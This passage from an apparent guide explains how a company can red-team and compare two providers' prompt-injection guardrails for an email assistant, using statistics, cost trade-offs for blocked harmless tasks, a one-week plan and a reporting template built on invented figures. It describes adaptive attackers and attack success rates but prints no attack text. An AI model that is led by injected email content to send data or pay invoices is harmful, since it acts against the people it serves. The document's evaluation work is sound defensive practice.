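| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

A's attack success rate is 20% and B's is 13%. The usual test for two separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that two equally resistant providers would show a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The team couldn't claim a difference at the conventional 5% limit.

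That test doesn't account for the fact that both providers faced the same scenarios. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the part of the variation in their scores that comes from the difficulty of the questions. The 18 scenarios that broke both providers and the 152 that broke neither don't favour either one. The evidence comes from the other 30, of which 22 broke only A and eight broke only B.

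If the providers were equally resistant, each of the 30 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,8)] / 2^30 ≈ 0.016

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios out of 30. This is McNemar's exact test. It is common wherever two systems answer the same questions, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare language models on Yiddish grammar. The same results that were inconclusive at 0.06 are now fairly good evidence that B resists this attacker better. The gap is seven percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly two to 12.

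The test assumes that the 30 scenarios are independent, but each of the 25 tasks appears in eight scenarios. If the 22 scenarios that broke only A all came from five tasks, and the eight that broke only B came from two others, a very cautious analyst would count seven results instead of 30. A split of five to two gives a p-value of about 0.45, which is too weak to show a difference between A and B. The team should check how the differences are spread over tasks before relying on the p-value of 0.016.

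Testing more providers means making more comparisons, which raises the chance that a difference will look significant by luck. Three providers make three pairs, so a simple correction divides the 0.05 limit by three, giving 0.017, which the example only just passes. Four providers make six pairs, which lowers the limit to 0.008, and the same result would fail. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model that handles several systems, shared questions and groups of related questions together. NIST recommends similar models, so a team with a statistician has better options than dividing by the number of pairs.

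Using A's and B's detectors together would not necessarily reduce the attack success rate to 9%, even though only 18 scenarios broke both. The attacker tailored its texts to one provider at a time and would write different ones for a combination. The two detectors might also interfere with each other, as in the set-ups that Chen and colleagues tested.

### When blocked work costs more than attacks

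In the same invented test, B blocked 40 of 1,000 harmless tasks and A blocked 5. At the company's volume of 100,000 tasks a day, B would block about 4,000 harmless tasks daily (95% range about 2,900 to 5,400) and A about 500 (about 160 to 1,160). The ranges don't overlap, so B almost certainly blocks more harmless tasks than A.

Let c be the cost of a blocked harmless task, L the average loss from a successful attack, and n the number of attackers per day who each make 20 attempts in a scenario like those tested. Choosing B prevents 0.07 × n successful attacks a day and blocks 3,500 more harmless tasks. B is the cheaper choice if:

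0.07 × n × L > 3,500 × c

which is the same as n × L > 50,000 × c. If each blocked task costs $1 of someone's time, the break-even loss depends on how often attackers come.

| Attackers | B is cheaper if the average successful attack costs more than |
|---|---|
| Ten a day | $5,000 |
| One a day | $50,000 |
| One a month | $1.5 million |

If the assistant only summarises mail, a successful attack might put a bad link in front of one employee, and A is probably the better choice. If it can pay invoices, one successful attack could cost more than $50,000, and B starts to look like the better choice. If each blocked task costs a company $20, perhaps because customers give up and go elsewhere, losses from attacks would have to be 20 times as high to justify B.

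The uncertainty in the attack results also makes the break-even loss uncertain. With one attacker a day and a cost of $1, the break-even loss would be about $29,000 if the gap were 12 points and $175,000 if it were two. A company that expects to lose about $50,000 per attack can't really tell from this test which provider is cheaper. It might then choose based on price or delay, or run more scenarios.

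Averages can also hide rare but severe outcomes, which OWASP advises against dismissing just because testers seldom saw them. If one successful attack could bankrupt the company, neither a 20% nor a 13% success rate is acceptable, and the company should remove the permission that allows the attack or require a person's approval.

The company could also use B only for risky tasks and A for the rest. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 daily tasks end in a message or payment to an outsider. If B's false positive rate stayed the same on those tasks, B would add about 175 blocked tasks a day instead of 3,500, and the break-even loss for one attacker a day would fall to $2,500. This works only if the system can tell in advance which tasks are risky and an attacker can't make a risky task look safe, so the team would have to test this arrangement as well.

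### Who does what

The in-house team knows the company's work, so it should write the scenarios, collect the harmless tasks and estimate the cost of each kind of error. An outside tester is better placed to supply the adaptive attacker, the expert hours and the unseen attacks, and to judge the results impartially. If the same people tuned the guardrail and wrote the attacks, they would tend to test only what they had already thought of. The contract should require a safe environment for destructive tool calls and logs from which the company can replay an attack step by step. Help Net Security lists such logs among OWASP's criteria for these vendors.

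Published outside comparisons can supplement this work. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a public plan for testing AI security products side by side. It includes a common baseline configuration, a brief check that each product works, tests for false positives, and a vendor review with a dispute process before publication. But the plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents, and its scenario on unsafe tool use does not evaluate how the agent is built. A company whose assistant acts autonomously would still need its own scenarios.

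After scoring, the team should show each provider the logs of its own failures and give it a week to object. The provider may notice that a setting was wrong or that the judge miscounted. If the team then corrects the test for one provider, it should make the same correction for every other provider.

Before the test, the team should ask each provider for:

- written permission, including which techniques and how much traffic it allows
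- its recommended settings for the agreed limit on blocked harmless tasks
- the exact versions of the model and guardrail, and whether it will announce changes
- whether another model sometimes answers in place of the one the customer chose
- how long it keeps test traffic, who can read it, and whether it trains on it
- its own attack success rates, with the attack budget and the attacker's name.

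A vague answer about versions or substitute models is a practical problem, because the team may be unable to say later what it tested.

### A version for one week

A team with only a week to test should ask for permission well before the week starts, since OpenRouter's approval alone could take all five working days. On the first day, the team can place the same reference attack in different parts of the system to check that each guardrail scans the content it should. This check may rule out a configuration.

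On the second day, the team can build 40 scenarios from the company's most common and most dangerous tasks, and collect 200 harmless ones. On the third, it can run a fixed list of attacks and five adaptive attempts per scenario, with the guardrails on and off. An expert can spend half of the fourth day on each provider. The team can check the results and write them up on the fifth.

A team can save time by using the ready-made version of the *AgentDojo* benchmark in Inspect Evals, which runs against a chosen model with one command. The team can then quickly compare models on their own in a simulated office, but the benchmark doesn't test the provider's guardrail or the company's own tools.

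A small test can detect only large differences. If A and B had the same true rates as in the larger example, the team might find four scenarios that broke only A and two that broke only B, which gives a p-value of about 0.69. Even if every difference favored the same provider, the team would need at least six for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The team would learn more from the harmless tasks, since it could expect B to block about eight of 200 and A about one. But if a guardrail blocked none of the 200, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 blocked tasks a day at this company.

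A week is therefore enough to find a guardrail that doesn't work or that interferes with normal use. If neither provider's guardrail shows such a fault, the test hasn't shown which is better.

### Reporting and retesting

The report should let someone who wasn't involved repeat the test and recalculate its results. The last column of this template continues the invented example.

| Item | What to report | Example |
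|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the company will do with the result | Choose A or B for an email assistant that can send mail |
| Attacker | Access, knowledge, feedback and number of attempts | An outsider who sends emails and sees the assistant's answers; 20 attempts per scenario |
| System | Versions, region, settings, permissions and dates | Both at recommended settings, tested on alternate days from 2 to 13 March |
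| Attacks | Source of the fixed list, attacking software and expert hours | 150 fixed attacks; one attacking model for both; 20 expert hours each |
| Scenarios | Number, how they are grouped, and how many were unseen | 200, from 25 tasks; all unseen |
| Judge | The rule for success, and the result of the hand check | The marked contract reached the test address; reviewers changed no results |
| Attack success rate | Broken scenarios for each provider, for both, and the range for the difference | A 40, B 26, both 18; seven points, with a range of two to 12 |
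| Guardrail off | The same counts without the guardrail | A 88, B 61, both 49 |
| Harmless work | Tasks blocked and tasks completed | A blocked 5 and completed 921 of 1,000; B blocked 40 and completed 890 |
| Delay and cost | Median and slowest 5% of completed tasks, and cost per task | A 4 and 9 seconds, 2 cents; B 5 and 14 seconds, 3 cents |
| Gaps | Checks that failed to run, and routes that nobody tested | 12 attempts repeated after outages; images not tested |
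| Interests | Who paid, who supplied the tools, and who reviewed the results | The company paid; neither provider owns the attack software |

In the example, both guardrails prevented more than half of the attacks that succeeded without them, but the guardrail-off row shows that B's model was already harder to attack than A's. If the company later changed models and kept B's guardrail, it might lose much of B's advantage.

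The team should rerun the fixed list and the harmless tasks whenever a provider announces an update, and every month in case a provider makes one without announcing it. Mikhalev reruns his test daily, and some of his counts of obeyed instructions change from one day to the next, so a difference of one or two scenarios is no reason to switch providers. The team should run the full adaptive test, with fresh, unseen attacks, whenever it introduces a new model, tool or permission.
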